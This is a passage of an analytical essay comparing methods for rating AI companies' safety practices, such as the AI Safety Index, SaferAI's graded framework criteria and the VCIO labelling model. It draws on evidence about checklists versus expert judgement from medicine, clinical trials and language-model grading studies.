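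Rounding affects the headlines too. The report says three companies failed, but xAI's 0.65 and DeepSeek's 0.47 are closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would fail. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report's table gives it a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the text beside the table still gives it a C+. One reviewer raising OpenAI's grade by a full letter in a single domain would have been about enough to close the gap, if all seven reviewers had graded that domain.

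Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower overall grade in the later one, and only Meta got a higher grade. The lower grades may reflect worse conduct, since several companies had weakened their commitments between editions, but the institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer. Readers can't remove the effect of these changes, as they could by leaving out new items on a checklist, because it is mixed into each reviewer's grade.

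### What the reviewers did with their discretion

The reviewers' assessment of promises to pause development shows what judgement can add to a checklist. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, but replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. A company could make a change like this and still satisfy an item such as "states when it would pause development". The reviewers faulted Anthropic for the change, as well as Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for retreating from earlier commitments. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and this judgement about its effect on other companies would be hard to reduce to a checklist item. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, but readers can't tell what it would have got without the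 retreat.

Reviewers also questioned whether companies were doing the right kind of safety research. A company that published many papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would score well on an item that counts them. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability as the main defence because "detection is not prevention". A company that notices its model planning something harmful still has to be able to stop it. The leading companies got no better than a D+ for existential safety, even though they had done more research than the others.

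The grades for companies without safety frameworks are harder to defend. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published none, yet Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D- in that domain, a low pass, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives zero for anything a provider's document doesn't mention, so all four would score zero under its rule.

In its advice to the three Chinese companies, the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. In its findings on safety frameworks, it reports instead that reviewers gave some credit for signing general safety commitments and rated Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai slightly higher for having dedicated safety teams. The teams may explain why these two passed and DeepSeek didn't, since DeepSeek works under the same national laws and signed similar commitments.

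A reviewer who cares about what restrains a company could reasonably give some weight to regulation. Chinese authorities can fine a company up to 5% of its turnover or suspend its service, while a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, as the retreat from pause commitments shows. But according to the evidence sheet for this domain, China's binding rules don't apply to it, which leaves mainly a voluntary standard on risk management. The domain is also supposed to assess published frameworks, so a reviewer who gives credit for regulation is answering a broader question than the one on the sheet. As a result, Z.ai's D- and xAI's D may rest on different things.

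Reviewers unevenly applied one of the new indicators, which covers military use of AI. The institute gathered evidence on it for every company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence contracts. Yet according to the report, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". They may have had good reason to single out Anthropic, given a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school. But with a fixed item, the rater would have had to score the other companies on military use too.

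The institute acknowledges "an inherent tension" between letting experts decide how much each indicator matters and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains, and says that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Its grade descriptors and shared evidence sheets reduce the inconsistency, but outsiders can't measure how much remains without seeing the individual grades. The report mentions one disagreement, about governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

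The choice of reviewers matters more when they have this much freedom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of them, including Russell, share strong concerns about advanced AI. Their expertise may explain these concerns, but a panel of equally qualified sceptics might have given higher grades for existential safety.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. It may be right about one indicator, which rewards companies for stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can hardly do that once anyone can download the model. But openness didn't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework, and its F in that domain has nothing to do with customers' freedom to adapt its models. Mistral also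 got an F on current harms, but it can't work out how much the indicator lowered that grade, because each reviewer chose the indicator's weight and the institute doesn't publish those weights.

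## The case for graded criteria with published reasons

A rater can use judgement and still show a company such as Mistral what lowered its grade. To do this, the rater breaks the standard into many graded criteria and publishes the evidence and reasons for each grade. The company can then name any grade it disputes and quote the sentence it thinks the rater misread.

Grading is useful because a company can weaken a promise without deleting it. In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A yes/no item on whether the framework provides for updates would get a yes both times. The nonprofit SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards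 and quoted both versions.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the twelve companies that published a framework after promising to at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The researchers read only the frameworks. For SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, they had read every public document, but that could favour large companies, which publish more, and they couldn't tell whether a practice described in an old research paper still continued. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a July 2025 edition that already had 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100%. SaferAI now keeps the method fixed so that readers can compare scores when a company revises its framework.

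The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that amount. Risk treatment covers the company's safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

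Each criterion has a checklist of what a good framework would contain, but raters don't award a point for each item. They compare the framework's wording with the checklist and choose one of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". At 75%, the framework addresses the criterion in substantial detail and leaves only minor gaps. At 90% it also deals with edge cases, and 100% is for exemplary work. The levels are closer together at the ends because SaferAI thinks that distinguishing no mention of a criterion from a bare mention takes more precision than separating the middle levels.

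One researcher gave the initial scores in three dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, their eventual agreement is weaker evidence of rater agreement than the 89.4% agreement in the transparency index, where two people scored each item independently.

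The team published 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. Each comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and advice on improving it. A letter grade alone, under Alaga and colleagues' rubric, doesn't provide these. The reasons and advice run to more than 100,000 words.

### Risk tolerance, from Meta's text to its total

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept. A complete statement of it gives both the size of a harm and its likelihood, such as less than a 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. SaferAI assesses this with three equally weighted criteria: whether the company describes its tolerance at all, whether it attaches probabilities, and whether it puts numbers on both severity and probability. A framework that fully meets the third criterion also meets the first two.

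Meta's framework lists the catastrophic outcomes it must "strive to prevent" in each area of risk, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for describing its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% on the same criterion because it wrote of "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Meta got 10% for probabilities because it expressed hope that people would learn to quantify risks but gave no figures, and 0% for a fully numerical tolerance. It also got 0% on two criteria about how it set the tolerance: consulting the public or regulators, and justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

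The table follows these scores up to Meta's total.

| Stage | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined | (75 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3 | 28% |
| Setting a tolerance, including the process | 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 0 | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29 | 27% |
| Overall | (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 | 21% |

The 29% in the third row is Meta's score for putting its tolerance into practice, and it contains an error. One part of the score covers the warning signs that a model has become more dangerous. Meta scored 50%, 0% and 25% on the criteria for this part, which have weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted average is 25%, but SaferAI printed 33%. The printed and calculated scores differ for ten of the twelve companies. Correcting Meta's score would lower its total by about 0.4 of a percentage point, and the total would still round to 21%.

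The weights are a bigger source of possible disagreement. After four rounds of averaging, Meta's 75% for describing its tolerance adds only 1.75 points to its total. A criterion on covering the known risks carries 5% of the total, while one on letting outside testers write their reports without interference, which no company promised, carries less than 0.2%. The first weight is about 27 times the second, and Scriven advises evaluators almost never to exceed a ratio of two to one. SaferAI set the weights by its own judgment of each criterion's importance. Readers who consider a promise of non-interference essential can recalculate the totals with a different weight.

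### The results and the peer ceiling

Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, got the lowest total, 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, but readers can check the quotations behind the scores.

The leading score is out of date because it applies to Anthropic's May 2025 policy. In February 2026, the company replaced that policy, including its promise to pause on its own.

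SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get under the usual weights if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted for each of the 65 criteria. For example, oversight, a part of governance, has two equally weighted criteria. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each got 90% on one for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic got 75% on the other for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. A company with both would score 83% for oversight, compared with the highest actual score of 50%, which Anthropic got.

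| Dimension | Highest company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling of 54% is three times the median. SaferAI takes this as a sign that companies could score much higher by copying one another. It suggests that the ceiling is highest for governance because companies can borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking or nuclear power, while perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a sound risk tolerance for advanced AI.

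The 54% ceiling warrants caution. For 16 of the criteria, the top score came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may find it easier to make promises that it will rarely have to keep. Taking the highest of twelve judgements also tends to select any that were too generous, so the ceiling is probably somewhat too high. Nor can a regulator use it to determine what score would be good enough. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and sets no pass mark.

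### Whether published reasons are enough

SaferAI concedes that its criteria measure whether a company promises a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold for its models, yet set it too high to catch a dangerous one. It could also commit to outside audits, then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. It may also break its promises. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model and its tests, although xAI had committed in its framework to share test results.

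The scores partly reflect quality. The description of the 90% level mentions "mastery of the subject", and some criteria require a company to justify its choices. For example, under the criterion on searching for unknown risks, a framework must state how much time and access the search team gets and explain why they are adequate. The fictional developer P would have to argue that two days with a model is enough. But a rater then has to decide whether the argument is convincing, which is the kind of evaluative question that narrow criteria were supposed to make easier.

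Graders can also reward detail in place of quality. Amazon got 74% for its measures against theft of its models, the highest of the twelve, largely because it described its security over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. The detail deserves some credit, because an outsider can check a named standard more easily than a vague assurance, but it doesn't show that the security would stop a determined thief.

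SaferAI also admits that the boundaries between levels, such as "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%), aren't always sharp. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all got 50% for rather different promises to pause development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at a critical level of capability but didn't address withdrawing models already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". A critic could say that SaferAI broke its own rule that hedged language scores lower. A defender could reply that shutting a system down would take it out of use, which OpenAI's promise doesn't cover. The criterion doesn't specify how to weigh a firm promise with a gap against a hedged promise without that gap.

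A single defensible change of level can reverse two companies' positions. Meta's promise applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A reader might think this makes the promise nearly worthless, because Meta could carry on whenever a rival's model was just as dangerous. Marking Meta down to 25% would take 0.8 of a point off its total and put it behind Google DeepMind, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers placed it.

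Published reasons let a reader find this disagreement, see the words that caused it and calculate how much it changes the score. This makes them more useful than a panel's unexplained letter grade. But two people can read the same quotation and still choose different levels, so someone has to make the final decision. Published reasons also can't make up for missing evidence. To judge whether a company's safeguards work, SaferAI would need internal documents and test data, which explanations of a published policy can't replace.

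### The VCIO model and VDE SPEC 90012

SaferAI uses the same seven descriptions for all 65 criteria, which is partly why the boundaries are hard to place. A rater could instead write separate grade descriptions for each question, as in VDE SPEC 90012, a German standard for AI products. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) set out the standard in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, written for VDE, an association for electrical, electronic and information technologies.

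VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, published the model with VDE as the basis for an AI ethics label. A value is a broad concern such as privacy, and criteria spell out what it requires. Indicators are questions that show how far a product meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, from A (best) to G (worst). In the terms used here, a VCIO indicator is a graded criterion and its observables are grade descriptors.

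One question under transparency, for instance, is whether the developer has documented where its data came from. The top grade requires structured datasheets with details of who collected the data and how they collected and handled it. Lower grades allow incomplete information or only a general account, and no documentation gets a G. Two raters could still disagree about whether information is "detailed", but they have much less room to disagree than if they were choosing between "partially" and "moderately" addressed.

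The model's developers acknowledge that nobody can deduce these questions from the value itself. People have to make new value judgements at each step from the value down to the questions. For example, the Bertelsmann Stiftung proposed environmental sustainability as a separate value, whereas Hauschke and Hildebrandt put it under fairness. Their other values are transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability.

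Raters combine the letters by a fixed rule. An A counts as 0, a B as 1 and so on, up to 6 for a G. For each criterion, the rater averages the numbers, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter. The rater then averages the criteria in the same way, with equal weights, to get a grade for the value. The rule still leaves some room for interpretation, because the standard requires rounding "to the next integer". Two As and a B average 0.33, which gives an A if "next" means nearest and a B if it means next highest.

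Some questions can override the average. If a product gets a G on a question that the standard treats as a necessary condition, the whole criterion gets a G, much like failing one of Scriven's bars. An A on a question that counts as sufficient gives the criterion an A. There are no such overrides when criterion grades are averaged into a grade for a value, so that grade can hide a complete failure on one criterion. For example, privacy has three criteria, and a product with an A for how it processes data, an A for consent and a G for protecting personal data would average (0 + 0 + 6) ÷ 3 = 2, and get a C for privacy.

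The rating gives one letter for each of the five values and no overall grade. Hauschke and Hildebrandt point out that one product may do better on privacy and another on transparency. There is probably no overall grade because combining the letters would require deciding how much privacy matters relative to transparency, which depends on the use. Hallensleben (2023), who led the project, contrasts descriptions such as "Privacy A, Transparency D" with explicit ethical rules about whose life matters more.

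VDE (2022) compares the scale to the energy labels on household appliances. But a reader who sees only five letters can't tell which answers produced them. According to the University of Stuttgart, one aim of the underlying model is to let people understand how a valuation came about, and for that they would need to see the individual answers too.

The grades also don't depend on how much harm a product could do. A program that reads medical scans and one that schedules a hospital's cleaners would get the same letter for the same quality of documentation. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade and leave that decision to buyers and public authorities, so the hospital could require an A for reliability from the scan-reading program and accept a C from the scheduling program.

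## Whether checklists or judges score more accurately

A hospital that requires an A for reliability needs that grade to be accurate. Two raters can give a program the same wrong grade, yet people often mistake agreement between raters for evidence of accuracy.

Suppose that 10 of 20 developers are safe and 10 are not. Two raters use a checklist item to record whether each developer has published a safety framework. They agree about all 20 developers, finding that 12 have one. Six of those 12 are safe. If the raters take a framework as a sign of safety, they are right about the six safe developers that have one and the four unsafe developers that don't. That is 10 out of 20, no better than tossing a coin. Two judges then study what each developer does. Each judge is right about 15 developers, but they share only one mistake, so they disagree about eight developers.

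| | Two raters using the item | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Developers they agree about | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts by each | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Kappa | 1 | About 0.2 |

The last row gives Cohen's kappa, a common measure of rater agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If each judge calls about half the developers safe, pₑ is about 0.5 and kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Anyone who saw only the kappas would choose the wrong pair.

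Judges who always agree can still be wrong every time, but disagreement does limit their average accuracy. When two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong. The judges disagree about 8 developers, so at least 8 of their 40 verdicts are wrong and their average accuracy can't exceed 80%.

### Formulas against expert predictions

The best-known case for fixed rules comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He asked how to turn facts about a person, such as test results and life history, into a prediction, for instance whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish the clinical method, in which an expert thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses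 them with colleagues, from the mechanical method, in which an equation or another fixed procedure produces the prediction. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method almost always did at least as well as the experts.

The advantage is smaller than this record might suggest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the experts came close to the formula or occasionally beat it.

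These studies compare ways of combining facts, which is only part of what a rater does. Later reviewers of the research concluded that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision. Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings as data, so a formula can use a judge's opinion as an input. A yes/no checklist is therefore not the only mechanical method. SaferAI's raters judge 65 narrow criteria and a formula combines their judgments, which fits this research fairly well. The AI Safety Index fits it less well, because each reviewer judges a whole domain before any averaging.

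The bigger difficulty in applying the research to AI safety is that the studies had known outcomes. To build a parole formula, researchers can take the records of a thousand released prisoners, weight each fact by how strongly it was associated with reoffending, and then test the formula on new prisoners. Nobody can do this for catastrophes caused by AI, because there is no long record of them. There are also too few companies. Even if researchers knew how safe each of the 13 companies in the transparency index was, many different sets of weights for 100 items would fit the data equally well.

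Checklists may not need carefully chosen weights. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas with equal weights often predict better than experts. But Dawes still needed to know which facts predicted the outcome, and in which direction. That isn't always obvious for AI. For example, publishing a detailed account of how a model failed its safety tests might improve safety by bringing in useful criticism, or reduce it by helping an attacker.

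Judges also lack outcomes to check their scores against. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis often finds out within weeks, but someone who overrates a company's defences against a catastrophe may never find out. Checklist users and judges could both test their scores against more common failures, such as leaks of users' data or dangerous answers from a chatbot. A score that predicted these would deserve more trust, though a company might handle common failures well and still be unprepared for a rare one.

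### Checklists in medical exams

Medical schools have compared checklists with judgement on the same performances. In a typical practical exam, a candidate treats an actor or carries out a procedure while an examiner watches. The examiner can tick off the required steps on a checklist or give a global rating, a grade for the whole performance or for a few broad aspects of it. Experienced doctors ought to score higher than students, which gives researchers a rough test of whether a scoring method is valid.

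Checklists have sometimes failed badly at measuring expertise. In a 1999 study by Brian Hodges and colleagues, medical students, trainee doctors and experienced doctors interviewed actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings but scored lower on the checklists than the less experienced groups, probably because experts need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis, while checklists give points for each listed question. In 1998, Glenn Regehr and colleagues had reported that global ratings given by experts separated levels of training better than checklists did.

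Checklists can also be unreliable, as one was in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which compares three ways of scoring 144 people on a certified emergency-care course. The checklist scores correlated at only 0.13 with a nine-item competency scale and 0.19 with a global performance scale, while those two scales correlated at 0.85 with each other. Scores on a separate knowledge test correlated with the competency scale (0.24) and the global scale (0.27), but their correlation with the checklist (0.14) could have been due to chance. The rating scales' link to knowledge was also weak, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The two scales may agree so closely partly because examiners formed one overall impression and marked both to fit it.

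Checklists do much better when the task is a fixed routine. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* covers a 22-item list for washing up and putting on a sterile gown and gloves. Rater agreement was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the scores separated novices from more experienced staff. The procedure has a correct sequence, so a list of the steps covers most of what it takes to do it well.

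*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes 45 physicians who made ultrasound scans of the heart. A checklist and a global rating both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. But each checklist item had a five-point scale, so the checklist was closer to a set of graded criteria than to a list of yes/no questions. The global rating took less time, so an exam that used it could include more cases and examiners.

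In 2015, Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues reviewed many studies comparing checklists with global ratings in simulation-based exams. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well with either method, but global ratings were more consistent from one part of an exam to the next. If the same holds for AI ratings, checklists may improve rater agreement less than their supporters expect.

Some AI safety measures, such as publishing a model's test results before release, are like scrubbing in for surgery because a company either takes the step or skips it. Deciding what to do about an ambiguous result is more like diagnosis, and a company with real expertise might sensibly skip a test that a checklist requires. However, the exam studies probably overstate how accurately judges would score AI companies, because the examiners watched the performance they scored, while people who judge AI companies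 mostly read the companies' own accounts.

### Quality scores for clinical trials

Medical researchers have also tried to score the quality of clinical trials, and their experience is evidence against adding up points. Jüni, Altman and Egger (2001) warn in *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials* that readers can't trust the conclusions of a review that pools several trials of a drug if those trials are flawed. To judge the trials, reviewers used scales that gave each one points for good features and summed them.

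In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues tested whether the choice of scale mattered. They used 25 scales to score 17 trials that tested whether low-molecular-weight heparin prevents blood clots after surgery better than standard heparin. For each scale, they compared the results of the trials that scored high with those that scored low.

| Number of scales | High-quality trials | Low-quality trials |
|---|---|---|
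| 6 | Little or no advantage | Clear advantage |
| 7 | Clear advantage | No clear advantage |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same drug, depending on which quality scale they chose. Good agreement between raters on each scale wouldn't prevent this, because the scales conflict.

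The total scores were not significantly associated with the trials' results, but one feature was. Trials in which the people assessing the results knew which drug each patient had received exaggerated the benefit of low-molecular-weight heparin by an average of 35%, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). In a total score, a trial can make up for this flaw with points from other items, some of which have little to do with accuracy. *Quality of studies included* explains that many scales reward a trial for calculating in advance how many patients it needed, which affects the precision of its result but not whether it is biased.

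Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, advises against summed quality scores. Since 2008, it has given its reviewers a tool for judging each main source of bias in a trial separately and recording their reasons. In the 2019 version, reviewers answer specific questions about each source, and an algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Reviewers can override it. A trial's overall rating is generally at least as bad as its worst single judgement so, much as with Scriven's bar, good marks elsewhere can't make up for a serious flaw.

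Cochrane's structure has not produced much rater agreement. Silvia Minozzi and colleagues reported in 2020 that four experienced reviewers who applied the revised tool had a kappa of only 0.16 for the overall rating. That is lower than the kappa for the two judges in the invented example, who were right three times out of four, whereas the accuracy of Cochrane's reviewers is unknown. Evidently, people who answer narrow questions and give written reasons can still read the same trial quite differently.

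It is also uncertain whether Cochrane's reviewers judge the right things. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) tested individual quality measures across many areas of medicine. According to *Quality of studies included*, the 276 trials showed no association between treatment effects and two popular measures, double blinding and allocation concealment. Double blinding keeps patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment, and allocation concealment keeps recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. The measures may still matter, since a flaw could exaggerate the effect in some trials and shrink it in others. But if researchers can't easily confirm the value of these measures with hundreds of trials, someone rating a dozen AI companies has little chance of confirming the value of an item about safety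 frameworks.

### Rater agreement in AI indexes

Among AI ratings, the transparency index has the most complete published record of rater agreement. Wan and colleagues report that its two scorers agreed 85.2% of the time in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. Stanford CRFM gives a kappa of 0.67 for 2023. Kappa for 2025 can be roughly estimated from the points awarded before companies replied, which averaged about 31 out of 100. Chance agreement would then be about 57% (0.31² + 0.69²) and kappa about 0.75. This is far above the figure for Cochrane's tool, but judging whether a company disclosed something is also much easier than judging whether a trial is biased.

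Even simple items take work before people can score them consistently. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes/no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. They chose yes/no items partly to reduce subjectivity. But they took the wording from the promises, and one indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which takes judgment to score. The scorers disagreed at first and had to write more specific criteria as they went.

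Their results also show how scorers can agree on a score that doesn't measure what it should. Companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 of the 16 got zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep quiet about its defences for security reasons. Two scorers could therefore agree about every zero without knowing which company's weights would be easiest to steal.

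Agreement between judges of AI companies is harder to establish, because neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI publishes independent grades from separate raters. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) provides better evidence. Legal experts who had attended a training session rated how probable it was that AI systems complied with particular articles of the European Union's AI Act. Three experts rated each written excerpt from 1 to 5. Their agreement was about 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for several raters and for near misses on a scale. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Leaving out some of the experts raised it to 0.786, so the result depended heavily on which experts were included.

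Another possible check is whether different methods rank companies in the same order. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* predicts that frameworks with high scores on its 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics such as Alaga and colleagues'. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks rank first and second in both SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index. But the institute's staff used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index, so the two results aren't independent.

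### Language models as graders

Recent studies that use language models as graders test more directly whether splitting a rubric into yes/no items helps. A researcher can have a model grade the same work thousands of times with different forms of the rubric, which would exhaust a human panel. The studies usually measure success by agreement with human experts. The models grade work such as essays, summaries and chatbot replies, so the results apply only loosely to judging a company's safety practices.

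Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used 50 instructions with five chatbot replies to each. Human experts had scored every reply twice, once from 1 to 5 overall and once with yes/no questions about each part of the instruction. Two older language models then scored the replies in the same two ways. The table shows how closely each model's ranking of the replies matched the experts' when both used the same scoring method, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

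| How the model graded | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes/no questions, asked separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes/no questions, asked together | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Splitting the rubric lowered agreement, and asking all the questions at once nearly eliminated it, because the models then strongly favoured "yes". The tau between the experts' own two rankings was also only slightly above 0.5, so the form of the rubric changed which replies ranked highest even when the same people did the judging.

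The results for student essays were mixed. On one topic, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437 with the human scores, while its separate scores for traits such as organisation and word choice ranged from 0.362 to 0.497. On another topic, the overall score did better than any of the separate trait scores. Adding context and three sample essays helped more reliably. On the first topic, it raised the range for the trait scores to between 0.472 and 0.554.

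*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of yes/no checklists only where a model's repeated verdicts were inconsistent. It covered eight models and six ways of writing the checklist, for 48 combinations. The selective checklists brought a significant improvement in 20 of the 48 when the task was to choose the better of two answers, but in none when it was to score a single answer from 1 to 5. Scoring a single answer is closer to a regulator's task of grading a company.

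The evidence for yes/no items is stronger when they are compared with items that allow partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), models and people graded long research reports item by item. Their agreement on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each verdict equally, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts. It fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when a third verdict allowed for partly meeting an item. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. But some of the drop comes from having more verdicts, since a grader who guesses at random among equally common verdicts scores about 0.5 with two and 0.33 with three.

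Clearer wording can also make model judges agree more with one another without bringing them closer to experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models grade the same material, found the parts of each rubric on which the models disagreed most, and had one of them clarify those parts. For summaries of news stories, this raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and another set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Merely presenting the rubric as a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement between the judges on two of the three datasets (from 0.577 to 0.556 on the summaries, for example).

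Adding more model judges does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best single model matched the majority of three human experts on 75.3% of overall preferences, while a majority vote of three models matched it on only 69.2%, though the margins of error are wide. On individual rubric items, the models were stricter than the experts, probably because they accepted partial fulfilment less often.

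Experts disagree enough to limit what any of these comparisons can show. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional tasks, two experts who marked rubric items as present or absent had a kappa of 0.589. The better models had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts. This makes a model a reasonable substitute for a second expert, but it doesn't show that either of them is right.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI-written medical answers met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, so replacing the strictest raters or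 rewriting the criteria would remove little of the disagreement. The odds of a split were more than twice as high when a conversation left out relevant information, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. Fuller disclosure by AI companies might similarly help judges agree, but probably not by much.

A rubric's content may matter more than its form. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes judges that had to pass correct reports and fail flawed ones. Using six handwritten checks, the judges passed 95.8% of the correct reports when the checks were written as a yes/no list, 97.9% when they were a single paragraph, and 95.8% when they were a set of 1-to-5 scales. They caught every flaw with all three forms. If there were 48 correct reports, which would fit these percentages, the forms differed by one report.

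Changing the checks had a much larger effect. With one set of automatically generated checks, every judge model passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. A report had to satisfy every check, so each added check was another chance to fail a good report by mistake. If 12 checks each wrongly failed 5% of good reports, independently of one another, only 54% would pass (0.95¹²). Judges with no checks passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a finding, because nobody had asked them to look for omissions.

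## Whether an indicator checklist can be neutral

Someone who writes a checklist of only factual items still decides which facts count, how much a developer must disclose to earn a point, how many points each subject is worth and what to do when an item doesn't apply. These choices can make the total score favour one kind of developer over another, even if every entry in the finished checklist is true.

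### Where values enter a list of facts

The 2025 transparency index has separate items for the energy used, carbon emitted and water consumed in training a model. Someone who values openness mainly as a way to prevent accidents might leave out all three, while an environmental campaigner might want more items like them. They want the score for different purposes, so facts about AI can't settle which of them is right.

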